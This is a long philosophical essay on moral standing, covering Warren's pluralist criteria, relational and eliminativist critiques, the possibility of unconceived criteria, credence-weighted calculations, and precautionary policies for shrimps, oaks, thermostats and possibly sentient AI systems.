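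The wild rat's treatment also depends on where it lives. In a forest where owls depend on rats for food, the Ecological Principle may raise the rat's status. Rats that ships brought to an island may eat the eggs of seabirds whose droppings fertilize the soil, and the principle then favours the birds. Under the Anti-Cruelty Principle, rangers may kill the rats only if there is no other feasible way to reach a goal that matters to humans or to beings whose status is stronger than sentience alone could give them. The seabirds qualify because of their ecological role. The rangers may therefore kill the rats if nothing else would protect the birds, but they may not use a slow poison if a quick one would work.

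Warren's theory gives less protection to rare plants than one might expect. Suppose an orchid species grows on only one hillside. Being alive gives it no more standing than a dandelion, and Warren does not list rarity as a criterion. The Ecological Principle protects the orchid only if it is important to its ecosystem, and a plant this scarce may have little effect on it. If botanists believe that the orchid matters for its own sake, the Transitivity Principle gives other people some reason to respect their view. But if nobody has discovered the orchid, picking it violates no principle that picking a dandelion would not also violate.

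### What holds the list together

*Mary Anne Warren on "Full" Moral Status* (Lovering, 2004) describes the method Warren relies on, called reflective equilibrium. A philosopher starts from her most confident judgements about particular cases and looks for general principles that would make them correct. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises one or the other. According to this method, Warren's seven principles belong together because they jointly fit the judgements. The philosopher Mary Warnock, reviewing Warren's book, agrees that having several criteria fits how most people feel, and quotes Warren's name for the approach, "ethical eclecticism".

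A principle's fit with people's judgements is a reason to take it seriously, but it does not explain why the principle is true, and sometimes there is a better explanation of the judgements. The Interspecific Principle fits the belief that people owe more to their pets than to wild animals. But a father's special duty to his daughter is separate from her standing, and the same seems true of what owners owe their pets. A stranger who can pull only one of two dogs from a river has no stronger reason, for the dog's own sake, to save the one with a collar. He may save it to spare its owner grief, but then he is acting for the owner's sake.

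Pluralists, who accept several criteria, have a better explanation of why agency, sentience and life could all confer standing. Each property gives people something different to do for a being's sake, such as respecting an agent's decisions, benefiting an animal that feels, or preserving a plant. Mogensen's case of Artemis separates respect from concern for welfare, and it isn't obvious that both must come from one source. Arsenic and carbon monoxide damage the body in different ways, but both are poisons because they damage it. Similarly, agency and sentience both confer standing if each gives every moral agent a reason to act for the being's own sake.

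But finding that arsenic is poisonous does not show that anything else is, and a good argument about sentience does not support the claim about life. Warren admits that logic alone is unlikely to persuade anyone of that claim, and compares accepting it to a "spiritual conversion". She also argues that people who accept it will look harder for ways to farm, mine and build without needless killing, which may improve humanity's chances of surviving. That benefit to humanity is a reason to want people to accept the claim, but it does not show that plants matter for their own sake.

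Warren wants a theory that covers a wide range of cases, but her argument for several criteria does not imply exactly seven principles. Someone could add an eighth, perhaps about rarity, without contradicting that argument. If Warren claimed that her list was complete, reflective equilibrium would do little to support the claim, because it tests principles only against beings that somebody has thought of. The Transitivity Principle covers a little more, since it includes anything to which other people attribute standing, but they too must have thought of it.

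### Lovering's criticism of "full" status

Warren believes that a being's moral status rises as it has more of the relevant properties, but only up to a threshold. On her view, a chimpanzee has a higher status than a mouse and a lower one than a normal adult human, while all normal adult humans have the same "full" status. Lovering criticizes two of her arguments for this view.

One practical argument is that few people could live well without the rights that go with full status. Lovering replies that this conflicts with Warren's own definition, on which the needs of a being with moral status matter in their own right and not merely because protecting it benefits people. He adds that a racist could use the same argument. If helping humans flourish justifies giving them full status, helping white people flourish could justify giving it only to them. Warren might answer that practical aims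 must not override what follows from a being's own properties, and that adults of every race are moral agents. But infants are not moral agents, and Warren concedes that their full status depends partly on practical considerations. The racist could therefore still deny it to infants who are not white.

The conflict with her definition seems decisive. Like Regan's appeal to a culture of respect, the practical argument gives a reason to treat people as if they had full status, for the sake of those who benefit. Warren could answer the racist better by saying that all these infants are sentient and that race is irrelevant to the moral status sentience gives them. That would make infants equal to one another, but not to adults.

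Warren also argues that a ceiling explains why most people rank a human above a mouse but do not rank one human above another. Lovering tests this with a case in which someone must destroy either an alien with the capacities of a normal human adult or a "quasigod" whose capacities are the same in kind but millions of times greater. If both have full status, it seems the person should toss a coin, which Lovering finds very hard to believe.

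This example is less convincing because the quasigod presumably has far more to lose, which gives the chooser a stronger reason to spare it even if the two have equal status. Lovering's judgement is also hard to confine to quasigods. If having a million times more of some capacity raises a being's status, it is unclear why having twice as much should not. If it did, a brilliant judge would have a higher status than her neighbour.

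The threshold itself raises a harder problem. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* asks why a certain degree of autonomy, for example, should bring a higher status when a very slightly lower degree does not. Many philosophers answer that the threshold is merely vague. The paper rejects this answer and proposes that crossing a threshold makes only a moderate difference, while large differences in status depend on how far beings are from it. It therefore concludes that nobody has a principled way to hold both that all persons are equal and that they are superior to other animals. If this is right, Warren has to give up either the equality of agents or their great superiority to mice. She could still say that several properties are each enough for standing.

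### Standing as a product of relationships

Warren treats a relation as one more thing that can qualify a being for moral status. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, reject the search for qualifying properties. They say people usually decide a being's status by arguing that a certain property is sufficient for moral status and that the being has that property. They doubt that anyone can know which property qualifies, or whether a particular animal or machine has it.

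They also think the argument gets the order backwards. People encounter a dog, respond to it as someone who matters, and only afterwards "find" a property that justifies their response. On this view, the dog's moral status depends on its relation to people and on how they decide to respond to it. Coeckelbergh adds that language helps to create status, because people who declare that a being matters partly make it so.

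This may be good psychology, but it does not show that properties fail to justify the response. A nurse may sense that a patient is seriously ill before she finds the infection, but the infection still made him ill.

A more serious objection is that the relational view leaves out beings to which nobody relates. Suppose a trawler's net crushes an octopus of an unknown species, and the crew throw it overboard with the mud, never noticing it. If standing arises from relationships, the octopus seems to have had no standing. A hen in a shed with thirty thousand others would have little more.

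Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can reply that this is what they are criticizing. They count the absence of social relations among the ways people turn animals into things, and give the example of industrial farming, which defines animals as raw materials. They also say that people who encounter an animal face an ethical demand before anyone knows its properties, so the relationship does not have to be friendly or familiar.

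This is a good reason to examine how people come to ignore hens, but it makes it harder to believe that relationships create standing. If the crew were wrong to ignore the octopus, it already mattered, so their response cannot be what made it matter. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could say that crushing the octopus was itself a relationship, but in that sense the crew also had a relationship with every stone in the net.

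Other critics, including Vincent Müller, worry that standing would vary from one society to another. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that standards people establish together are still standards, and that individuals cannot change a status their community has established just by thinking differently, because it is a social fact. But the status of enslaved people was also a social fact, and it lasted for centuries. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to criticize such exclusions, and to do so they need a standard that the slaveholders' society did not set.

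Henrik Sætra objects that relational theories still depend on properties, because how people relate to a being depends on what it is like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh accept a role for properties as they appear to people within a relationship. But a toy dog can whimper convincingly, while a crab in pain makes no sound that moves anyone. Someone who comforts the toy and boils the crab has made a mistake that is hard to explain without mentioning what each can actually feel.

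The relational view is plausible as an account of how people come to attribute standing, and read that way, it is compatible with any of the criteria already discussed. If it is meant to explain what gives a being standing, it is another criterion, under which a being qualifies by having a relationship. The octopus is a counterexample to the claim that such a relationship is necessary.

### Doing without the general notion

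In *Drawing lines* (2004), James Rachels argued that no property qualifies a being for moral consideration in general, because each property matters only for particular kinds of treatment. A being's capacity for pain gives people a reason not to cause it pain, but whether they have a reason to tell it the truth or let it choose where to live depends on what else it can do. One such reason can apply without another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a farmer may have good reason not to make her cows and chickens suffer, but she need not worry about sharing out food fairly between them.

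Rachels had already argued this way about torture, as VanDeVeer explains in *Defending Animals by Appeal to Rights*. Humans can suffer pain, so they have an interest in not being tortured, and so they have a right not to be. Some animals can suffer pain too, so by the same reasoning they have the same right. Rachels never mentions standing in this argument. The step from an interest to a right needs support, since a runner has an interest in winning a race but no right to win it. But even if an animal has no right not to be tortured, its pain is still a reason not to torture it, which is all the later proposal requires.

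Sachs (2011), in *The Status of Moral Status*, argues that people could always make their point more clearly without the term "moral status". A doctor who wonders whether an embryo has moral status could ask instead what reasons there are against freezing it, experimenting on it or destroying it. The chapter *Moral Status* replies that the term is convenient and captures the general idea of a being that matters apart from its usefulness to others. This is a fair defence of the word, but the doctor will still need answers to the narrower questions.

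*Why the Concept of Moral Status Should be Abandoned* (Horta, 2017) argues that the concept fails in a different way for each thing people mean by it. If they identify status with the capacity for well-being or an interest in living, it is an arbitrary criterion. If they use it to give some beings' interests more weight than the equal interests of others, the consequences are implausible. For example, if intelligence raises status because it is valuable, then using our intelligence should take priority over our well-being. There could also be "status monsters", beings with such great capacities that their interests would outweigh those of everyone else combined. If status means only that a being deserves consideration, Horta finds the term trivial and confusing.

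Rachels's strongest objections are to ranking beings by status, and a philosopher can accept them without giving up the concept of standing. Anyone who accepts his narrower reasons can use them to define standing. A being has standing if there is at least one kind of treatment that every moral agent has a reason to give it, or to spare it, for its own sake. Dogs have standing in this sense because people have such a reason not to hurt them, whether or not anyone uses the word "standing".

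The dispute over necessary conditions disappears for some kinds of treatment. Nobody can cause pain to a being that cannot feel it, so the capacity for pain is trivially necessary for a claim against being hurt. A biocentrist has no reason to deny this, since her concern for an oak does not depend on whether it can feel pain.

The same dispute arises over killing. McMahan (2021) imagines individuals that feel pleasure and pain but have no memories, desires, hopes or fears. People would have a reason not to hurt such an individual, but it is unclear whether they would have any reason, for its own sake, not to kill it painlessly. A Vulcan is the opposite case. Nobody can hurt her, but Chalmers thinks killing her would be monstrous, while Smithies denies that it would wrong her. Their disagreement does not depend on the concept of moral standing.

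The claim that sentience is necessary for standing now means that no treatment of a non-sentient being matters for that being's own sake. A single exception would refute it, for example if killing a Vulcan mattered for the Vulcan's own sake. To establish the claim, a sentientist would have to examine every kind of treatment or find an argument that covers them all. Smithies argues that a being without feelings has no welfare. His argument covers many kinds of treatment, but only those that would matter because of their effects on welfare. It does not cover interfering with Artemis's choices if, as Mogensen thinks, that would wrong her even though she has no welfare.

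Under Rachels's proposal, the same dispute therefore recurs for most kinds of treatment, but more precise positions become possible. Someone can hold that sentience is necessary for a claim to be helped but not for a claim not to be interfered with, a distinction that a yes-or-no answer about standing would hide. The proposal also makes it harder to claim to have found every reason to act for a being's sake, because that would require knowing every kind of treatment that could matter and every property that could make it matter.

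## Could there be criteria nobody has thought of?

Suppose a philosopher holds that rational agency, sentience and life are each sufficient for moral standing. A thermostat has none of these, but she can conclude that it lacks standing only if she also accepts the completeness claim, that no other property is sufficient. Calling sentience necessary does not avoid the problem, because it implies that no property, even one nobody has thought of yet, could give standing to a being that feels nothing.

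She might be wrong about the thermostat because it feels something, or because some property she has never considered is enough for moral standing and thermostats have it. Research on sentience could correct the first mistake, but it could not reveal that some other property matters.

### Three defences of a complete list

One defence of completeness appeals to the meaning of the words. A being has standing if it matters for its own sake, and it is natural to think that only something with a welfare has a sake. If so, nothing without a welfare could have standing, whether it is a thermostat or a kind of being nobody has imagined, and whatever other properties it has. Mogensen finds versions of this idea in David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum, who limit moral status to beings with interests, and in Chalmers, who at one point defines a being with moral status as one whose welfare people need to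 take into account.

Artemis, Mogensen's agent without feelings, is the obvious problem for the view that moral standing requires welfare. If she has no welfare but people wrong her by overriding her choices, then acting for someone's sake cannot always mean acting for their benefit. If a defender of the view kept the word "standing" for beings with a welfare, people could wrong Artemis even though she has no standing, and we would have to ask which other beings without standing they could wrong.

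Even if moral standing requires a welfare, it is unclear which properties give a being one. Delon accepts that all and only welfare subjects have moral status, and argues that agents without feelings can be welfare subjects. An unknown criterion might be a way of faring well or badly that nobody has recognised. Janna Thompson proposed a stricter limit that includes only beings with a point of view. *A Defense of Environmental Ethics* objects that an ethics centred on points of view has contributed to our environmental problems. That may be true, but it does not show that the limit is mistaken. A better objection is that Thompson's limit does not follow from the meaning of "sake", since someone who says she waters a tree for its own sake may be confused about trees but is not misusing English.

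*Towards a Contractualist Account of Moral Considerability* (1994) rejects attempts to fix the scope of morality by definition. It argues that without a substantive moral theory, we can describe the role that considerability plays but cannot work out which things have it. That seems right, but the definition still restricts what an unknown criterion could be like. Rarity, beauty and great age, for example, may all be reasons to protect a thing, but they are not obviously reasons to protect it for its own sake.

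A list of criteria can give the right answers about familiar cases, including adults, newborns and dogs and leaving out stones and spoons, and still be incomplete, because a longer list can give the same answers. Suppose one list contains only sentience and another adds some property K. If every being with K that anyone has thought about is also sentient, the two lists agree about every case anyone has considered, so judgements about those cases can't favour either list. Jan Narveson raised a more general version of this objection against Regan, arguing that two contradictory principles could both fit our intuitions. Regan replied that fit with considered beliefs was only one of his tests, and that simplicity was another.

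Simplicity favours the shorter list, since nobody should believe in K without some reason. This makes each candidate for K unlikely, but there may be many candidates, so the chance that at least one is a real criterion may not be small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers still find it hard to explain why infants have a higher moral status than most animals, which is some reason to doubt that their accounts would handle cases nobody has discussed.

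She could also set the list aside and appeal directly to the judgement that a pebble has no standing, which most people are surer of than they are of any moral theory. This is a reasonable way to deny standing to pebbles, and it doesn't require claiming that the list is complete. But it is less independent of the list than it looks, because people who are asked why a pebble doesn't count will probably say that it isn't alive and can't feel anything, which are the criteria they already know. Sebo also warns that we may intuitively undervalue properties that humans lack.

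We are most likely to get a complete list of criteria from a theory of why anything matters. Hedonists believe that only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves. If they are right, nothing is good or bad for a being without feelings, so a hedonist whose ethics is only about welfare can exclude all such beings without examining each one. A contractualist could try something similar by arguing that every duty comes from principles people would agree on.

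This is the right kind of argument, because a theory about the source of all moral reasons covers beings nobody has imagined. But explaining why pain matters does not show that only pain matters. Korsgaard's argument for the standing of animals would be no weaker if something else gave standing to forests, and Rawls thought his contract theory covered only part of morality. The hedonist has to show that her theory is the whole truth about value, and her evidence is again its simplicity and its fit with cases. She cannot be more confident that her list is complete than she is that hedonism is true, unless a rival theory would produce the same list.

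### Lists that once looked complete

People in the past were often confident about who counted, and many of them now seem to have been badly wrong. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that we probably are too. He thinks almost every society has unknowingly been guilty of a moral catastrophe, meaning serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many of its members share responsibility. Like the Romans, we know what moral progress we have made but not how much remains to be made. They congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people.

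Williams also has an argument that does not depend on history. He lists seven kinds of mistake a society could make, beginning with mistakes about who has moral standing. Suppose that, for each of 15 independent practices, we are 95% confident that it is not catastrophically wrong. Our confidence that none of the 15 is catastrophically wrong should then be 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%. He adds that we might be wrong about an issue nobody has raised.

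Both arguments give us reason to think that we have gone wrong somewhere, but neither shows that we are missing a criterion, because a society can have a good criterion and apply it badly. Courts in the American South, for example, tried enslaved people for crimes, which makes sense only if the defendants could understand the law and choose to obey it. Slaveholders already relied on a criterion in court that, applied consistently, would have shown them that the people they enslaved had moral standing.

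Animals are a less clear case. According to Sebo, Western philosophers used to overestimate what it takes to matter and underestimate which beings meet that standard. Evidence that crabs feel pain corrects a belief about crabs without changing the criterion. Accepting sentience as sufficient, when many had required rationality, did change the criterion, but the idea was very old. In the third century, Porphyry argued that people can treat animals unjustly, because animals feel pain and fear, but not plants, which feel nothing. Biocentrism gained attention in Western ethics only recently, but some forms of Buddhism and Hinduism have traditionally contained biocentric views (Carter 2005, *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism*).

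Even Williams's example of a catastrophe his readers have probably never considered depends on a familiar criterion, sentience. He imagines that every human brain contains a second conscious mind, confined to one hemisphere and taking orders from the mind in the other. The United States would then have about 300 million slaves whose boredom and frustration nobody has tried to relieve. Discovering this would be horrifying, but anyone who thinks sentience is sufficient for moral standing could already explain why those minds matter.

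The historical record therefore contains many false claims to have a complete list of criteria, but few, if any, criteria that nobody had thought of. Philosophers who said that only rational beings count were wrong to treat their list as complete, but the criterion they left out was already in old books. We should perhaps worry less about criteria nobody has imagined and more about ones we have heard of and dismissed. This is only partly reassuring, because Porphyry's argument was no help to someone who had never come across it, and a criterion well known in one tradition may be unheard of in another.

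A criterion could also go unnoticed if everything we have met that satisfies it is sentient. Every rational agent we have met also has feelings, so philosophers had to imagine cases such as Artemis to ask whether agency would be enough without them. If some other property accompanies sentience just as reliably, our judgements about people and dogs would all be correct, and we would have little reason to look for that property until we met something that had it but felt nothing.

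People have sometimes granted moral standing too widely as well as too narrowly. Leshem (2026), in *Law's Shifting Circles*, criticizes the popular story that American law has steadily extended its moral concern, though she thinks it is largely true of human beings. Lawmakers once treated God and the nation as having moral status too, and some of that status passed to objects connected with them, such as sacred buildings and flags. In an 1837 Delaware case, the indictment accused the defendant of blasphemy "to the great dishonor of Almighty God". Legislators who protect churches today usually appeal to the rights of worshippers, public order or the building's cultural value.

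The changes have also gone in more than one direction. Congress required "In God We Trust" on all American coins in 1955, during the Cold War, and in 2006 the Senate came within one vote of proposing a constitutional amendment against flag desecration. Legislators began passing laws against cruelty to animals in the nineteenth century, but the number of chickens, cows, pigs and turkeys in the American food system rose from 5.2 billion in 1987 to more than 10 billion in 2022.

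A believer in moral progress can reply that adding animals and dropping flags are both corrections, so people are gradually getting better at identifying the beings that matter. Leshem answers that the changes have been too irregular, and too dependent on circumstances, to support this. Her evidence is about what lawmakers believed, so it cannot settle whether flags ever had standing, but it does complicate the argument from history. According to that argument, our list is probably too short because past lists were too short. If some past lists were too long, ours may also contain something we ought to remove. Sebo thinks wrongful exclusion has been the more common mistake, and he may be right, but Leshem wonders whether a later generation will dismiss even the exalted status of human beings as magical thinking.

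### Unconceived alternatives in science

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford described a similar problem in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, but this works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. A mechanic can find out why a car won't start by elimination because mechanics know nearly everything that can go wrong with a car, but physicists studying the basic structure of matter have no comparably complete list of possible theories.

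Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, says Stanford's argument combines two older worries, that the evidence may fit more than one theory and that successful past theories turned out to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the worry about evidence with children who play violent video games. If these children are also more aggressive in the playground, the games may be the cause, but bullying or neglect at home could cause both the gaming and the aggression. Similarly, sentience might be only a sign of moral standing, while some third property is its ground.

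Mizrahi, in *The Problem of Unconceived Objections*, extends Stanford's argument to philosophy. In another paper, Mizrahi sets out the original in three steps:

1. Past scientists typically failed to conceive of alternatives to their successful theories.
2. So present scientists fail to conceive of alternatives to theirs.
3. Therefore, we should not believe present theories insofar as they result from elimination.

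Mizrahi thinks philosophers have just as regularly failed to foresee objections. He adds that anticipating objections to a claim is different from supporting it. This distinction applies to the claim that a list of criteria is complete. A sentientist who has answered the biocentrists, the holists and Floridi has dealt with the rivals she knows about, but she has not given a positive reason to think there are no others.

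A new scientific theory usually conflicts with the one it replaces, as Einstein's theory of gravity conflicts with Newton's, but a new sufficient condition for moral standing would conflict only with the claim that the old list was complete. If someone showed that some new property is enough for standing, dogs would still have standing because they can feel. An unforeseen criterion could not show that sentience was never sufficient, though an unforeseen objection might.

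Stanford also has better historical evidence for unconceived scientific theories than there is for unconceived moral criteria. Physicists agree that general relativity superseded Newton's theory and that Newton's followers had not thought of it. Moral philosophers have no agreed example of a criterion that later proved correct after nobody had conceived of it. Ruhmkorff argues that even in science, Stanford has not given enough evidence that plausible alternatives to current theories are likely to exist, and the case for unconceived moral criteria is weaker than Stanford's.

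Whether we should expect unconceived criteria depends on how well people have looked for them. Dellsén makes this point about scientific theories in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, arguing that the likelihood of unconceived rivals depends on such things as how scientists organise their work and how long ago the theory appeared. Suppose, for illustration, that we start with a 0.5 probability that a further criterion exists. If there is a 0.9 probability that philosophers would have thought of it by now, their failure to do so lowers the probability that it exists to about 0.09. If there is only a 0.2 probability that they would have thought of it, their failure lowers it only to about 0.44.

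The search for criteria of standing has been long but not very thorough. People have argued about animals and plants for more than two thousand years, but in 1978 Goodpaster still felt the need to separate what deserves consideration from how much it deserves. Everyone who has searched has also been human, and if Sebo is right about our biases, humans would be especially slow to notice a criterion they do not meet.

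### What metaethics changes

How far a criterion could be beyond human understanding depends partly on what makes moral claims true, a question in metaethics. Robust realists think that moral facts do not depend on what anyone believes, wants or would agree to. On their view, a property could be sufficient for moral standing even if no human ever thought of it. Perhaps no human could think of it, just as no dog can understand prime numbers.

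Williams addresses his paper to fellow realists. He says that escaping his argument from many possible mistakes would require a systematic reason for thinking moral catastrophes impossible, such as non-realism. A simple relativism, on which whatever a society believes about morality is true for that society, does provide such a reason, but other views on which morality depends in some way on the people who have it may not.

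Constructivists, for example, hold that moral truths are whatever follows from the standpoint of beings who value things, or from a procedure such beings would accept. People can easily fail to notice what follows from their own standpoint. Korsgaard thinks anyone who values herself is committed to valuing other animals, though most people have never noticed this. They may have other commitments nobody has worked out, just as there are theorems nobody has proved. But a constructivist cannot accept a ground of moral standing that valuers would never endorse, however well they reasoned.

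Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes, such as a commitment to treating certain beings with care. Simon Blackburn explained how an expressivist can admit that her attitudes might be mistaken. She means that some improvement in her outlook, by her own standards, might change her mind. On this account, an unknown criterion is one she would adopt if she were, for example, better informed or more imaginative. Andy Egan objected that she then cannot make sense of the thought that she has made a mistake that would survive every such improvement. A realist can make sense of that thought, and many people feel that they can too.

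However, a realist may also have doubts about grounds that no agent could ever recognise. Standing is supposed to give every moral agent a reason, and it is hard to see what a reason would be if nobody could act on it. Williams thinks a sincere Nazi acts wrongly even if his mistake is innocent, and that morality sometimes condemns people for failing in duties their information did not reveal. But a Nazi could in principle have learned that he was wrong. If a ground that nobody could learn about gives no one a reason, realism allows little more in practice than constructivism does.

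All of these theories except simple relativism allow for an unknown criterion, though none makes one likely. Someone who is unsure about metaethics therefore should not be certain that the list of known criteria is complete.

### Putting numbers on an unknown criterion

A person who is unsure which theory is right can divide her confidence among several and keep some back for theories nobody has thought of. Suppose she does so as follows, with invented numbers:

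- 0.10 for the view that rational agency alone gives standing
- 0.60 for the view that sentience alone does
- 0.10 for the view that life alone does
- 0.20 for some criterion nobody has thought of

"Alone" means that the property is both necessary and sufficient. The four views are therefore rivals, and because her credences add up to 1, she is treating exactly one of them as true. She can then work out how likely a being X is to have standing by adding up what each view contributes:

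P(X has standing) = 0.10 × P(X is a rational agent) + 0.60 × P(X is sentient) + 0.10 × P(X is alive) + 0.20 × u

Here u is the chance that X would have standing if the unknown view were true. Since nobody knows what that view is, u could be anything from 0 to 1. The formula also assumes that her doubts about X, such as whether it feels pain, are independent of her doubts about the theories.

| Being | Rational agent | Sentient | Alive | Total from known views | Chance of standing |
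|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Oak | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.006 + 0.10 = 0.106 | 0.106 to 0.306 |
| Thermostat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.20 |

The unknown view makes every range 0.20 wide and gives no reason to rank one being above another. The shrimp ranks above the oak and the thermostat because its lowest figure is higher than the highest figure for either of them, and that is due entirely to the views we know about. The ranges for the oak and the thermostat overlap. The thermostat would rank above the oak only if its u were more than 0.53 higher, and we have no information about the unknown criterion that would support such a difference.

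Not knowing what a criterion is gives us no reason to think that half of all objects meet it, so it doesn't justify setting u at 0.5 for everything. Doing so would give the thermostat a 0.10 chance of standing, and the same chance to a teaspoon, the teaspoon's handle and every grain of sand on a beach.

For adult humans, u should be close to 1, because nobody would take seriously a theory that denied them standing. The same is true of newborns. But sentience and life contribute only 0.70 to a newborn's probability of having standing, and the unknown view can add at most 0.20, so the total cannot exceed 0.90. The other 0.10 belongs to the view that only rational agents count, which excludes newborns. Most people are much more than 90% sure that newborns have standing, so they should give that view far less than 0.10. Judgements about cases can therefore correct carelessly assigned credences,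 though they cannot show that a list of criteria is complete.

The example also leaves out some known theories, such as Warren's and the view that sentience and life are each sufficient for moral standing. Suppose our philosopher moves 0.20 from "sentience alone" to "either sentience or life". The oak's minimum then rises from 0.106 to 0.304, almost as much as the unknown view could change it. She should therefore check that she has included pluralist theories before she worries about unknown criteria.

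If someone proposed a plausible new criterion, she could reasonably take its probability from the 0.20 she had set aside for unknown criteria. But the proposal would also be evidence that other criteria remain undiscovered, so she might not need to reduce the 0.20 by much.

She can add her credences only because at most one of the views can be true. Suppose she is instead 0.9 confident that sentience is sufficient for standing and 0.3 confident that life is. Both claims could be true. A dog is both sentient and alive, so adding the credences would give it a 1.2 chance of standing, which is impossible. She has to subtract the chance that both claims are true. If the claims are independent, that chance is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, so the chance that at least one is true is 1.2 − 0.27, or 0.93. The dog's chance of standing is at least that high, since it might also have standing for some other reason.

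A thermostat meets neither sufficient condition, so her credences in those conditions allow its probability of having moral standing to be anything from 0 to 1. The upper limit of 0.20 in the table came from the 0.80 credence she had given to views on which one known property is the only criterion.

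## How to treat beings that meet no accepted criterion

Uncertainty about a being's moral standing can be empirical, about whether the being has a certain property, or moral, about whether that property confers standing. A cook about to boil shrimps may be empirically uncertain whether they can feel pain. A forester about to fell an oak knows that it is alive, but may be morally uncertain whether being alive is enough for standing. Sebo thinks that plants feel nothing and that only sentient beings have standing, but he admits that he could be wrong about either, so he has two separate reasons to give plants a little consideration.

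Experiments can reduce the cook's uncertainty but not the forester's, though the forester could read the arguments about whether life is a criterion for moral standing. No such arguments exist for a criterion nobody has thought of.

Most precautionary principles deal only with empirical uncertainty. McClelland assumes that sentientism is true and asks how to treat AI systems that may or may not be sentient. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long likewise assume that conscious beings merit consideration, and ask how likely it must be that a being is conscious before people owe it consideration. Bradley and Saad are an exception, since they ask how likely a system is to have moral interests, whatever those interests depend on.

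### Four policies and three beings

The table applies four policies to a shrimp, an oak and a thermostat, and counts both kinds of uncertainty.

| Policy | Shrimp | Oak | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude a being until someone shows that it has standing | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Include it if its chance of standing is at least 1 in 1,000 | Included | Included, if life has even a small chance of being sufficient | Nobody can say |
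| Take proportionate precautions if its sentience is a realistic possibility | Precautions for some species, research on others | No precautions | No precautions |
| Weigh its chance of standing by what is at stake for it | Counts substantially | Counts a little, or almost nothing | Nobody can say |

Excluding beings until someone proves that they matter is simple, but it can do terrible harm. Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) describes the case of Kate Bainbridge, who developed brain inflammation at 26 and did not respond to anyone for about five months. Her carers presumed that she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she wrote that the suction through her mouth had terrified her and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

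If we wait for proof before including a being, we may also wait forever, because Jonathan Birch doubts that scientists will ever conclusively settle which beings are sentient. Rawls's warning about withholding justice from people who seem to lack a sense of justice is another reason not to wait. But exclusion is much easier to defend when the only doubt is whether the being meets some unknown criterion. Bainbridge's carers had a specific possibility to consider and could have acted on it by talking to her, while a person holding a thermostat has no comparable possibility to consider.

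#### Including whatever has a non-negligible chance

Sebo told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a being merits some consideration if it has a reasonable, non-negligible chance of mattering, even if it probably doesn't matter. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* illustrates this with a person in a coma. If you don't know whether she can still suffer, you should not inject her with a drug that would cause her agony if she can.

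Sebo and Long defend this policy by comparing it with drunk driving, which is wrong even though most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone. They set the threshold at a one in a thousand chance of being conscious. They chose this high figure to be generous to sceptics, and they think the right one is much lower. Other philosophers who think people may ignore very small risks have generally put the cutoff between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion.

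A being's passing the threshold does not by itself rule out any action toward it. Suppose a being has a one in 40 chance of having moral standing, and an action has a one in 40 chance of harming it if it does. The chance that the action harms a being with standing is then one in 1,600. On Sebo and Long's view, a person may ignore a risk that small, but she has to consider the being to calculate the risk.

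The threshold can also cover moral uncertainty. In an interview with International Policy Digest about his book *The Moral Circle* (2025), Sebo said that many different capacities or relationships might be sufficient for standing. An oak could therefore pass because it is alive. But the policy can't be applied to a criterion nobody has thought of. The earlier illustration reserved a credence of 0.20 for such a criterion, so the thermostat would reach the threshold of one in a thousand if it had a 0.005 chance of meeting it. Nobody can tell whether the chance for a thermostat, or for a teaspoon, is above or below that.

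Even familiar criteria can be difficult to apply with a numerical threshold. McClelland objects that any estimate of the chance that an AI system is sentient has a large margin of error, so we often cannot tell which side of the threshold the system is on. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that combines a person's confidence in different theories of consciousness with evidence about a particular system. For current language models, it gave results from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. The researchers checked the model partly by whether it gave sensible results for a thermostat, so it can't provide independent evidence that thermostats are unconscious.

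#### Precautions for realistic candidates

In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Jonathan Birch (2025) proposes that decision makers ask whether a being is a "sentience candidate" or an "investigation priority" instead of asking whether it is sentient. He bases these categories on evidence, without setting a numerical threshold. A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help people identify welfare risks and design precautions. A being that falls short of this is an investigation priority if more research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

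Jonathan Birch counts some shrimps as sentience candidates and others only as investigation priorities. Cold-water prawns are in the first group because he includes their whole suborder, which also contains crabs and lobsters. Most farmed shrimps are penaeids, which belong to a different suborder and are in the second group. He would still require companies that farm penaeids to obtain a licence and follow a code of good practice if no welfare rules apply.

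Anyone whose decisions put a sentience candidate at risk should consider what precautions would be proportionate. Jonathan Birch would leave this judgement to a body such as a citizens' panel. If someone proposed a ban on boiling prawns without stunning them, the panel would ask whether the ban is permissible in principle, reduces the risk enough, goes further than necessary, and fits with how society handles similar risks. He thinks this ban would pass.

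Jonathan Birch finds no credible evidence of sentience in plants, according to the summary in *The edge of sentience in animals* (2024), so an oak belongs in neither category. Being unable to rule out sentience in oaks is not enough to include them, since at present we cannot conclusively rule it out in anything. Plants adjust their growth to their surroundings, and botanists sometimes describe this as "choosing". In *Disentangling sentience from developmental plasticity* (2023), Birch replies that animals also develop flexibly, and nobody takes this as evidence that they feel anything, because sentience results from an animal's development and does not guide it.

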